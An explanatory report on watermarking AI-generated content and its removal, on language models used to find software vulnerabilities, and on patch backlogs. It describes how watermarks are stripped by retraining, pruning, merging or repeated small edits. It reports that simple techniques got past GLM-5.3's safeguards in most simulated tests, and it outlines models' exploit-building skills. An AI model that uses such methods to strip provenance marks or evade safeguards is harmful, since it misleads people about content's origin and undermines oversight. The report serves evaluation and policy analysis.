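Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, briefly retrained the decoder of a latent diffusion model, the part that turns a compressed picture into pixels. Every picture it then produced carried the same watermark, a hidden string of 48 bits. A separate network reads the bits from a picture. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match the developer's string about half the time, so at least 41 of the 48 would match by chance in only about three pictures in ten million.

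The method identified more than 90% of pictures after the researchers cropped them to a tenth of their content, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. Detectors that need no watermark, such as BitMind's, perform far worse.

These tests altered the images but not the model. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that further training of the decoder removed the watermark with little loss of image quality. Developers who host their models don't have this problem, because users never have access to the decoder.

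Open models did help researchers develop these watermarks. Fernandez and colleagues needed a generator they could retrain, and the team that designed the green list tested it with open models. But the resulting watermarks are most reliable on hosted models.

### How long marks last in open language models

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) sets out what a mark in an open language model has to withstand. It lists four common changes:

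- **Quantization** stores the weights with less precision, so that the model needs less memory.
- **Pruning** sets some weights to zero.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further, for instance on a company's own documents.

People modify models for ordinary reasons, such as getting a large one to run on a laptop. A watermark that doesn't survive these changes will disappear even from the work of people who aren't trying to hide anything. In the paper's tests, the methods available at the time were not durable.

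Later watermarking methods last longer. *MarkTune* (2025) builds on GaussMark, which adds a small random pattern to some of the weights and tests a text for statistical traces of that pattern. MarkTune trains the model further to strengthen those traces while keeping the writing good. The table gives the share of marked texts it detected when 1% of unmarked texts were wrongly flagged. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a large rise would suggest the writing had got worse.

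| Change to the model | Marked texts detected | AUROC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 99.5% | 5.04 |
| Pruning (20% of weights) | 83.8% | 98.8% | 5.49 |
| Quantization (8 bits) | 75.4% | 98.1% | 5.27 |
| Merging (equal parts) | 58.4% | 94.9% | 5.18 |

After merging, the model was about as fluent as before, but the test missed two in five marked texts. Most of this loss doesn't show up in AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be useful. Even with the model unchanged, a false alarm rate of 1% is too high where marked texts are rare. The researchers did not test retraining all the weights or training a model of a different design to imitate the marked one.

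*OpenStamp* (2026) compares four watermarking methods, including its own and one called Unremovable, on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned each marked model on up to 60 million tokens of web text, about 0.003% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2, and tested it every 500 steps. All four watermarks weakened, but OpenStamp's held up best.

A watermark's strength also depends on the kind of text. *OpenStamp* cites a 2025 finding that, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which make up most chatbot use.

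Some watermarks with much better survival figures help a developer prove that somebody has copied its model, but they don't help a reader find out whether a model wrote a particular article. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that was still detectable nearly 100% of the time with a tenth of the model pruned, and that also survived quantization to 8 and 4 bits. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tests a similar watermark, which a checker reads by comparing the model's weights with the original ones.

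### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can be "strong" in a precise sense. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without making the content significantly worse. The proof assumes that the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether a piece of content is a good response to the original request;
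- make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that can lead, given enough of them, from one good response to almost any other.

The proof assumes that most requests have many good responses. The detector must treat nearly all of them as unmarked, or it would constantly flag human work. After enough small changes, the content is still a good response but has almost no connection to the model's original, so it is no more likely to carry the mark than something a person wrote.

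The attacker needs neither the secret key nor the marked model's weights, so the result applies to hosted models too. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, including the green list, and on image watermarks, and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Open-weight models probably help the attacker, who can use one to judge and change another model's output.

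The theorem's assumptions don't always hold. Some requests have very few good responses, although this also gives a model little room to hide a mark. It can also be hard to judge whether a long technical document is still correct after many changes. Proving that a mark can be removed doesn't show that people will remove it. The theorem still allows weaker marks that survive a defined list of changes, such as cropping and compression, and that most people never try to remove.

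Open release reduces the work needed to remove a watermark. Abusers of a hosted model have to remove the watermark from each item separately, whereas one person can alter an open model once and share the result, as people already do with retrained image models. Everyone who downloads the altered model then gets unmarked content.

### Publishing the watermarking tool

A developer can publish a watermarking tool without publishing a generator, and defenders benefit in different ways.

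In October 2024, Google DeepMind published the code for SynthID-Text, a watermark applied during sampling. The software draws several candidate tokens and chooses among them in a tournament decided by secret random functions. Google had tried it on about 20 million responses from its chatbot Gemini and found no meaningful difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. The code lets any developer mark its own service's text and lets researchers test the method. Outsiders still couldn't recognise Gemini's writing, because that takes Google's secret key. SynthID-Text also didn't solve the problem of open weights, since people who run a model themselves can leave it out, as they can any other sampling mark.

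In January 2024, Meta released AudioSeal, a watermark for speech, publishing both the network that adds the mark and the network that detects it. AudioSeal marks every fraction of a second separately, so the detector can locate a few false words inserted into a genuine recording. A bank or broadcaster can run the detector on its own computers, without sending voice recordings to another company.

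But abusers can use a public detector too, to check whether an altered recording still triggers it. AudioSeal's designers found that their watermark was much more vulnerable to attackers who had the detector's weights, and advised keeping those weights confidential. Anyone who has the marking network can also mark a genuine recording to make it look fake. A company can reduce both risks by training its own private version and offering detection as a service that limits the number of checks. It would still benefit from Meta's release, which included the method as well as the weights.

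Google never published its SynthID tools for images, but they are much more widely used. In May 2025, the company said it had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID. In November 2025, it let people check images for the watermark in the Gemini app. Google could do this quickly because it runs both the generators and the detector.

### Signed records

A signed record labels a file without altering its content. The main example is C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software records how it made or edited a file, signs the record with a secret key, and attaches it to the file. Anyone can verify the signature, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the content or the record. But the record is lost if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it from an uploaded file.

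A developer that releases a model's weights can't safely include its signing key, because anyone who had the key could sign false records. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's marking law, normally requires companies that sign it to keep their keys secure. It makes an exception where the setting makes this impossible, such as when a system runs on the user's own computer. A signature from such a system is weak evidence because the key may have been exposed.

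The same Code encourages companies to record more about a file's origin. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, interprets this as encouragement to put that information in C2PA records.

Signed records are more useful for genuine material. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, and a newspaper can sign the version it publishes. Signing doesn't require cooperation from the developers of generators, so open weights don't undermine it. But most genuine pictures have no signed record, so a missing one doesn't prove that a picture is fake.

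### What Europe asks of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks must be machine-readable, and providers must offer a way to detect them. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

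According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a developer who publishes only a model, without making it part of a system, has no duty to mark anything, though the Commission encourages building in marks. A complete system, such as an image-making application, isn't exempt just because it has an open-source licence. If another company turns the model into an application, that company must mark the output. It may use a mark that the model's developer supplies, but it remains responsible for whether the mark is good enough.

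The Guidelines also exempt people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the separate duty to label deepfakes. One example is a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. If that person runs downloaded weights with their own software, perhaps nobody has a marking or labelling duty under the Act, though other laws may forbid the deepfake.

The law requires marks to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. Providers don't have to adopt methods that are still experimental, so they probably don't have to use the marks that researchers have trained into language models.

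According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. Slaughter and May (2026) report that this draft sought to impose firm obligations on model developers who signed, whereas the final version only encourages them to add marks. The change is consistent with the Act, which regulates systems, but it removed the only part aimed directly at open weights.

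The remaining encouragement is also fairly loose. The European Commission's final text uses "model watermarking" for a mark added while the model runs, which includes sampling marks that the user of an open model can leave out. Companies that sign must forbid people to remove the marking data from files, but developers who release under an open-source licence need only say in their documentation that leaving it in is good practice.

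The other commitments suit hosted services better. Images, sound and video need two layers of marking, usually a signed record and a watermark. Plain text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs only a watermark. Detection must normally be free, but a company can restrict its text detector to verified experts while such detectors remain unreliable. By 2 February 2027, companies must make their watermark detectors work together so that people don't have to try each one.

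The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part for providers. They include companies that publish weights, such as Meta, Mistral, Resemble AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Stability AI, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are not on the list. Alibaba's absence matters because its open-weight Wan models account for much of the AI-generated sexual video that researchers have counted. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that their systems comply.

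It is too early to know how well any of this works. Garina notes that marking tools have no common benchmarks yet, so companies will begin by testing their own. Slaughter and May say it is also unclear who is liable if someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to hide a mark in images, video and audio, though not in text, and to provide a free detection tool. If a developer licenses its system to others, the licence must require them to keep the marking function. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that function. For open weights, the revocation requirement is mostly symbolic, because revoking a licence doesn't delete any copies.

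An October 2025 amendment moved the law's start date to 2 August 2026 and added a rule that could affect open models more. From January 2027, websites that offer generative systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required marks. Unlike the European rules, this rule applies to the sites where people download the weights. Its effect may depend on whether a model whose marking program is optional counts as adding the marks.

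China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Online services that generate such content must add a hidden label to each file's metadata, and in many cases a label that people can see or hear. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when they find one, or when they have other reasons to suspect that content is AI-generated. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for this. The labelling duties fall on online services, so Alibaba must label what its Chinese applications produce but has no separate duty to build a watermark into the weights it publishes.

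### Is a removable mark still worth having?

Supporters of watermarking reply that most people never change a default. Someone who makes a birthday card or an advertisement has no reason to remove a watermark, so even a weak one could label most AI-generated content. This argument is reasonable, and a weak watermark would help a platform label synthetic content in general, but it would help much less against people who intend to deceive.

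Suppose a platform receives 100,000 images, of which 10,000 are AI-generated, and 9,000 of these carry a watermark and are labelled. The share of AI-generated images among the unlabelled ones falls from 10% to about 1%, so users have good reason to trust unlabelled images more. But suppose 100 of the AI-generated images are meant to deceive, and their makers all used models that don't add watermarks. None of those 100 gets a label, so labelling the other images makes people more likely to believe them.

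Some deceivers are surely careless, which would improve the result. A watermark can also help investigators afterwards, or help a journalist spot an AI-generated picture before publishing it. But even a permanent watermark would do little against sexual deepfakes, which don't need to deceive anyone, or against voice fraud unless somebody is checking the call.

Watermarks trained into a model's weights may be most useful when companies are careless about marking their output. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority added adequate machine-readable marks. Many companies build their products on someone else's model. If the original developer had trained a mark into that model, these products would carry it without further work, as long as it survived the companies' own fine-tuning and compression. Survival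 rates under ordinary changes therefore matter at least as much as survival rates under deliberate attacks.

A watermark is also useful only if someone checks for it. Stable Diffusion was released with a watermark, but no major platform is known to have checked uploads for it. Hosted models have the same problem. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real.

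## Have open models or closed ones found the software flaws that defenders fixed?

In most publicly documented fixes where the model is identified, the model was closed. In the best-documented case, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in its Firefox browser with help from a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has announced that it found thousands of flaws with one of its models, but it found them before it published that model's weights. Open models have advantages in price and privacy, but the defenders who benefit most from these have little reason to publish what they find.

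### How a model searches for flaws

Programs contain mistakes that let an outsider do something the programmer never intended, such as read a private file. Researchers automated parts of the search for such mistakes decades ago. Fuzzing, for example, means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Language models can also read unfamiliar code, guess where it might go wrong and write a test of the guess, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* A typical search goes like this:

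1. The model reads part of a program, and other software fetches the files that this part depends on.
2. The model forms a hypothesis, for instance that the program trusts a number from the user without checking it.
3. It writes a test that should make the program misbehave if the hypothesis is right.
4. Other software runs the test on an isolated copy of the program. A crash is evidence of a flaw. If nothing happens, the model revises its hypothesis or moves on.
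5. The model drafts a report and a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw. People then review both.

A harness is the software that gives the model its input and runs its tests. Mozilla built its harness on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. The harness runs many searches in parallel, discards duplicate results, and passes the rest into the process engineers use to check patches and include them in a new version of Firefox.

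People call the result of almost any of these steps a "bug", so published counts are hard to compare. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a candidate report, which is only a suspicion, from an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed. The two counts can differ widely. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a software company's blog post, cites an example from the paper behind CyberGym, a test of models' security skills. The models in that paper caused 759 crashes, from which people confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. Several crashes can come from the same flaw, so the other 750 weren't all false alarms. But counting every crash as a discovery would have inflated the total about 84-fold.

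### Fixes that came from closed models

Defenders were already using language models to find software flaws before 2026. Google had a bug-finding system called Big Sleep. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between systems that find and patch flaws automatically.

The clearest figures for individual models come from Firefox. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a commercially available hosted model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company withheld this model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to it for defensive work. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271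 bugs for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, counting all sources. If those include all 271 found by one closed model, that model, which the public couldn't use at the time, accounted for nearly two thirds of the month's fixes.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger total for Glasswing as a whole, with the selected defenders finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is weaker evidence than the Firefox figures because it counts flaws found rather than fixed, and because it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restricted release worked. The Firefox figures come from the organisation that had to repair the flaws.

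Neither figure shows that defenders needed Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such a model, which may also be expensive and hard to get. Finding 271 bugs with Mythos Preview and 22 with Opus 4.6 also doesn't show that Mythos Preview is twelve times better, because Mozilla may have searched longer or used a better harness the second time.

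### What open models have found

The largest claim for an open-weight model is about Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the company announced on 14 August 2026. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. They included flaws in operating systems, browser engines and network software, and some were about 40 years old.

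These discoveries did not depend on open release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had therefore found the flaws with a model the public couldn't download, and a company that never published its weights could have done the same. The total is Z.ai's own figure and counts flaws found rather than fixed, so it can be compared with the 10,000 from Glasswing but not with Mozilla's fixes.

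Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, which uses the model to scan collections of code for vulnerabilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln as a service, so programmers can use it without running the weights themselves. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models made specifically to find flaws in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Publishing such a model doesn't protect software until somebody uses it and fixes the flaws it finds.

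The comparison is somewhat unfair to open models, which have had less time. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Some discoveries by open models may also go uncredited, because people who report flaws don't have to say what found them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some people called "Black October". Open models may well have found some of those flaws, but the number of disclosures doesn't show how many.

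### Weights, tools and source code

The program that defenders are examining, the harness, and the model's weights can each be open or closed. People who credit "openness" with a discovery don't always say which they mean.

Firefox, the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg are all open-source, so anyone can read their code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found long-standing bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. A closed model can read public code as easily as an open one can. These discoveries are good evidence for publishing source code, since outsiders could examine the programs and suggest repairs, but they are not evidence for publishing model weights.

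The harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, can also matter a great deal. In June 2026 the security firm AISLE claimed that its agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. If the company's claim about its own product is right, a good harness can make up for not having the most capable model. Pesoli and colleagues also argue that the useful ability lies in the whole process, and recommend combining language models with fuzzing and other older methods.

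A harness, the software that calls a language model, can be open even when the model is closed. After the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems became public, so other defenders could study and reuse them. These new users can connect them to a hosted model or an open one. A small team might gain more from a free harness and a subscription to a hosted model than from free weights and no harness.

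To isolate the effect of open weights, researchers would have to run open and closed models in the same harness on the same programs, then count the flaw reports that maintainers accepted. The closest existing work is a series of government tests, which mostly measure attacking skill.

### How far behind are open models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' security skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

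AISI used two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research and cryptography. They range from tasks suited to a technical person with little security experience to tasks suited to someone with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. The table shows which older closed model each open model matched, and the average cost of the tasks that both models solved every time.

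| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The second kind of test is a simulated attack on a company's network. The main simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. This result sets the upper end of AISI's estimate. Long runs on this network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

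AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. The prices are those that the developers advertise, but AISI ran the open models through other providers. The per-task comparison also leaves out every task that either model sometimes failed, so it shows that open models are cheap for work well within their ability, but not what a difficult search would cost.

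The estimate is also a limited guide to defence. The tasks measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses, not whether it can write a patch that a maintainer would accept. Many security tests also give the model part of the answer. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model information about a flaw and tests whether it can build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. A model may do well when somebody points it to the right code but still fail to find the same mistake in a large program. It may also raise so many false alarms about sound code that nobody notices the real flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, more than Anthropic's Fable 5, but this doesn't mean it would find more new flaws in Firefox.

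### The gap since July

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model in July and planned to publish the weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for security work at its release, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, with 32% against 24% on ExploitBench. But Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program does, the most serious outcome in that test, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

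Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, so an open developer reproduced that result within about three months. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, which completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its score on a combined index of security tests matches what closed models scored six to seven months earlier. The average gap on Epoch AI's index of general ability has been four months since January 2026, so open models seem to trail by more in security than overall. In October the testing firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an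 open model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's July range. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests and methods, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened. But the same number of months can represent a larger difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as it usually does to measure their capabilities.

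Defenders with access to the newest closed models can therefore look for flaws that open models are unlikely to find yet. For other defenders, the best available model may be six months old.

### Early access for selected defenders

Several developers have tried to use the gap to give defenders a head start. Anthropic has Glasswing, and OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). OpenAI also offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, which it made more permissive in June 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

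Z.ai used a much shorter version of the same arrangement. It gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers get a comparable model, and two weeks is not long to confirm and repair flaws in hundreds of projects.

The length of the Glasswing head start is less certain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, nearly five months later. Fasano and colleagues treat that release as the point when attackers gained a similar ability to build complete exploits. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. But on Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, GLM-5.3 only matched closed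 models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both accounts may be right, since the index combines many tests and a model can catch up in one skill before others. For the flaws that are hardest to find, the head start may have lasted longer than five months.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, an open developer, argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source programmers and smaller security teams, not only to those a few closed developers select. The objection has some force because small projects also have flaws, and a selection process can easily miss those projects. A closed developer could answer it by giving more defenders access, without publishing any weights.

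Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, Moonshot tried to make the model less able to attack by removing security-related material from two stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports results from the company's own test, in which a model receives a program's code and a short hint and has to build an exploit. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%, so it kept most of its ability to attack. Moonshot didn't report how much the change affected the model's ability to find flaws for defenders to fix. That ability probably fell too, because defenders use much of the same knowledge as attackers.

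### When a cheaper model is good enough

Low prices are one of the main arguments for open models in defence, but the price of the model is only part of the cost of a confirmed flaw. Pesoli and colleagues set out the calculation. If *G* is the cost of generating candidate reports, *V* the cost of checking them, *N* the number of reports and *s* the share that are real, then each confirmed flaw costs

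(*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*).

Where people do most of the checking, a model's accuracy is worth more than a low price. Suppose a model produces 759 candidates, of which nine are real, as in the CyberGym example. If the model costs $10,000 to run, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each candidate, the checking costs $37,950 and each confirmed flaw costs about $5,300. An open model that did the same work for a tenth of the price would reduce the cost per flaw to about $4,300. A model that found twice as many real flaws among the same number of candidates would reduce it to about $2,700, even at the original price.

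A cheap model makes more sense as a first filter to choose which code a better model examines. Suppose a company has 10,000 files, and each costs $12.50 to examine with a closed model and $0.28 with an open one, the prices AISI found for its own tasks. Using the closed model on every file would cost $125,000. If the open model examined every file and the closed model examined only the most suspicious tenth, the total would be $15,300. The filter might miss three in ten of the flaws the closed model would have found, but the company could search about eight times as much code for the same money.

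The filter could also be a small closed model, such as Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which costs a fifth as much as Opus 4.6. Open models therefore save money only if they cost less than the cheapest closed model that can do the job. That saving is large if DeepSeek's prices are typical of open models and small if GLM-5.2's are.

Privacy is a stronger reason to use open weights. A bank or a defence contractor may be unwilling, or forbidden by contract, to send its source code to an outside company. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open models, and also that developers can't later withdraw or change them. Pesoli and colleagues give these reasons, along with cost and access, for thinking it unsafe for defenders to depend on a few providers. Moonshot makes a similar case for using open models on old code that rarely gets a security review. Much of that code is private, so outsiders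 with a better model can't examine it.

This kind of use also leaves the fewest traces. Mozilla develops Firefox in public and publishes its security fixes, whereas a company that repairs its internal payment software has no reason to announce the flaw or name the model that found it. The lack of published fixes is therefore only weak evidence that open models have achieved little on private code. It is stronger evidence for open-source software, where maintainers would have seen the reports.

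## Do fixes reach users before attackers exploit the same flaws?

Attackers often exploit flaws before fixes reach users. Google's investigators found that attacks on the exploited flaws they tracked in 2025 began, on average, about a week before a patch existed. Organisations took a median of 43 days to finish fixing flaws that attackers were already using. For widely used software, the main limit on defence is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Open-weight models make finding flaws easier for both attackers and defenders, but they help much less with checking reports and with reviewing and installing patches.

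A fix takes several steps. Someone finds the flaw, the software's maintainers confirm it, a programmer writes a patch, and the vendor releases it. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any point before that last step.

### How a deadline speeds up a patch

The disclosure of software flaws is the best-measured case of openness speeding up defence. The finder usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a protected period. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long that period should be. In the model, the vendor bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it tends to release patches later than would be best for society. A body that coordinates disclosure can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the period.

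A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that finishing a patch in *τ* days costs the vendor $1 million divided by *τ*, because hurrying is expensive, and that customers lose $10,000 a day until the patch comes out. In thousands of dollars, the total cost is

1,000/*τ* + 10*τ*,

which is lowest at 10 days. A vendor that bears a quarter of its customers' losses minimises 1,000/*τ* + 2.5*τ* instead, and takes 20 days.

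Now suppose the finder will publish the flaw on day 10, and attacks will then raise customers' losses to $100,000 a day. Each further day would cost the vendor $25,000 and save it less than $10,000, so it releases the patch on day 10. The total cost falls from $250,000 to $200,000. With a five-day deadline, the vendor would still take just over six days, so attackers would have the details before the patch was released, and the total would rise to about $340,000.

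In a 2010 paper in *Information Systems Research*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a vendor patching a still unpatched flaw at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. They combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Open-source vendors also patched faster than closed-source ones.

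The study was observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The data are from the early 2000s and cover when vendors released patches, but not whether customers installed them or suffered fewer attacks.

The finding is good evidence for publishing flaws after a reasonable wait, but it applies poorly to publishing model weights. With a disclosure, one vendor learns about one flaw and gets a deadline to fix it, whereas publishing weights gives everyone a tool for finding flaws in any program without informing vendors what to fix. A deadline also helps only if the vendor can work faster, and a volunteer with a long queue of reports often can't.

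### The queue of unchecked reports

That queue is growing because models can write reports faster than people can check them. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports, about five for each of the 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla accepted. If an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. For comparison, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that produced several dozen findings. Checking can therefore cost as much as searching, although the checking figures are estimates, not Mozilla's records.

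Pesoli and colleagues also extend the previous section's formula to include repair. As before, the model costs *G* to run and produces *N* reports, of which a share *s* are real. If checking one report costs *v*, preparing a tested patch *r*, and reviewing and releasing it *t*, each accepted fix costs

*G*/(*Ns*) + *v*/*s* + *r* + *t*.

The model's price affects only the cost of the search. Suppose a search like the Firefox one costs $20,000, each check costs $150, and each real flaw needs $600 to prepare a patch and $450 to review and release it. Each fix then costs about $2,700. With a free model that was equally accurate, each fix would still cost about $1,800.

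A commercial security team can budget for fixing flaws, but in many open-source projects volunteers do it on nights and weekends. They may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code, establish which versions are affected, test the patch for side effects and coordinate a release. False reports also take up their time. Pesoli and colleagues think complaints about "AI slop" miss the deeper problem that many companies depend on this software but pay little towards its upkeep. They propose that whoever searches for flaws should also check the results and send maintainers a tested patch.

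Some organisations have changed how they pay for reports of security flaws. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reports in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. In April 2026 it adjusted its rewards for Android and Chrome to favour the reports it finds most valuable. Pesoli and colleagues expect such programmes to pay less for suspicions and more for reports with a reliable test and a proposed fix. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving many poor AI-written reports.

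The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended its weekly list of new vulnerabilities on 28 September 2026. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, links the change to an AI-fuelled "avalanche" of bug reports. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that CISA now directs federal bodies to prioritise flaws by real-world risk. The agency is also moving vulnerability reports to a more automated platform, as Poireault (2026) describes in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*.

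### Gold Eagle

The largest American attempt to manage the queue is Gold Eagle, a clearing house for vulnerability reports. An executive order established it on 2 June 2026, and the government launched it in July. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle collects reports from different industries, ranks them, coordinates checks and reduces duplicate scanning. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, says that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it.

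In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a Gold Eagle tool that helps validate vulnerability reports and identifies duplicates, according to Jamison (2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). This could save maintainers a good deal of work, since people who run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. But private companies and American states are setting up their own sharing schemes, so a maintainer may still hear about one flaw through several channels.

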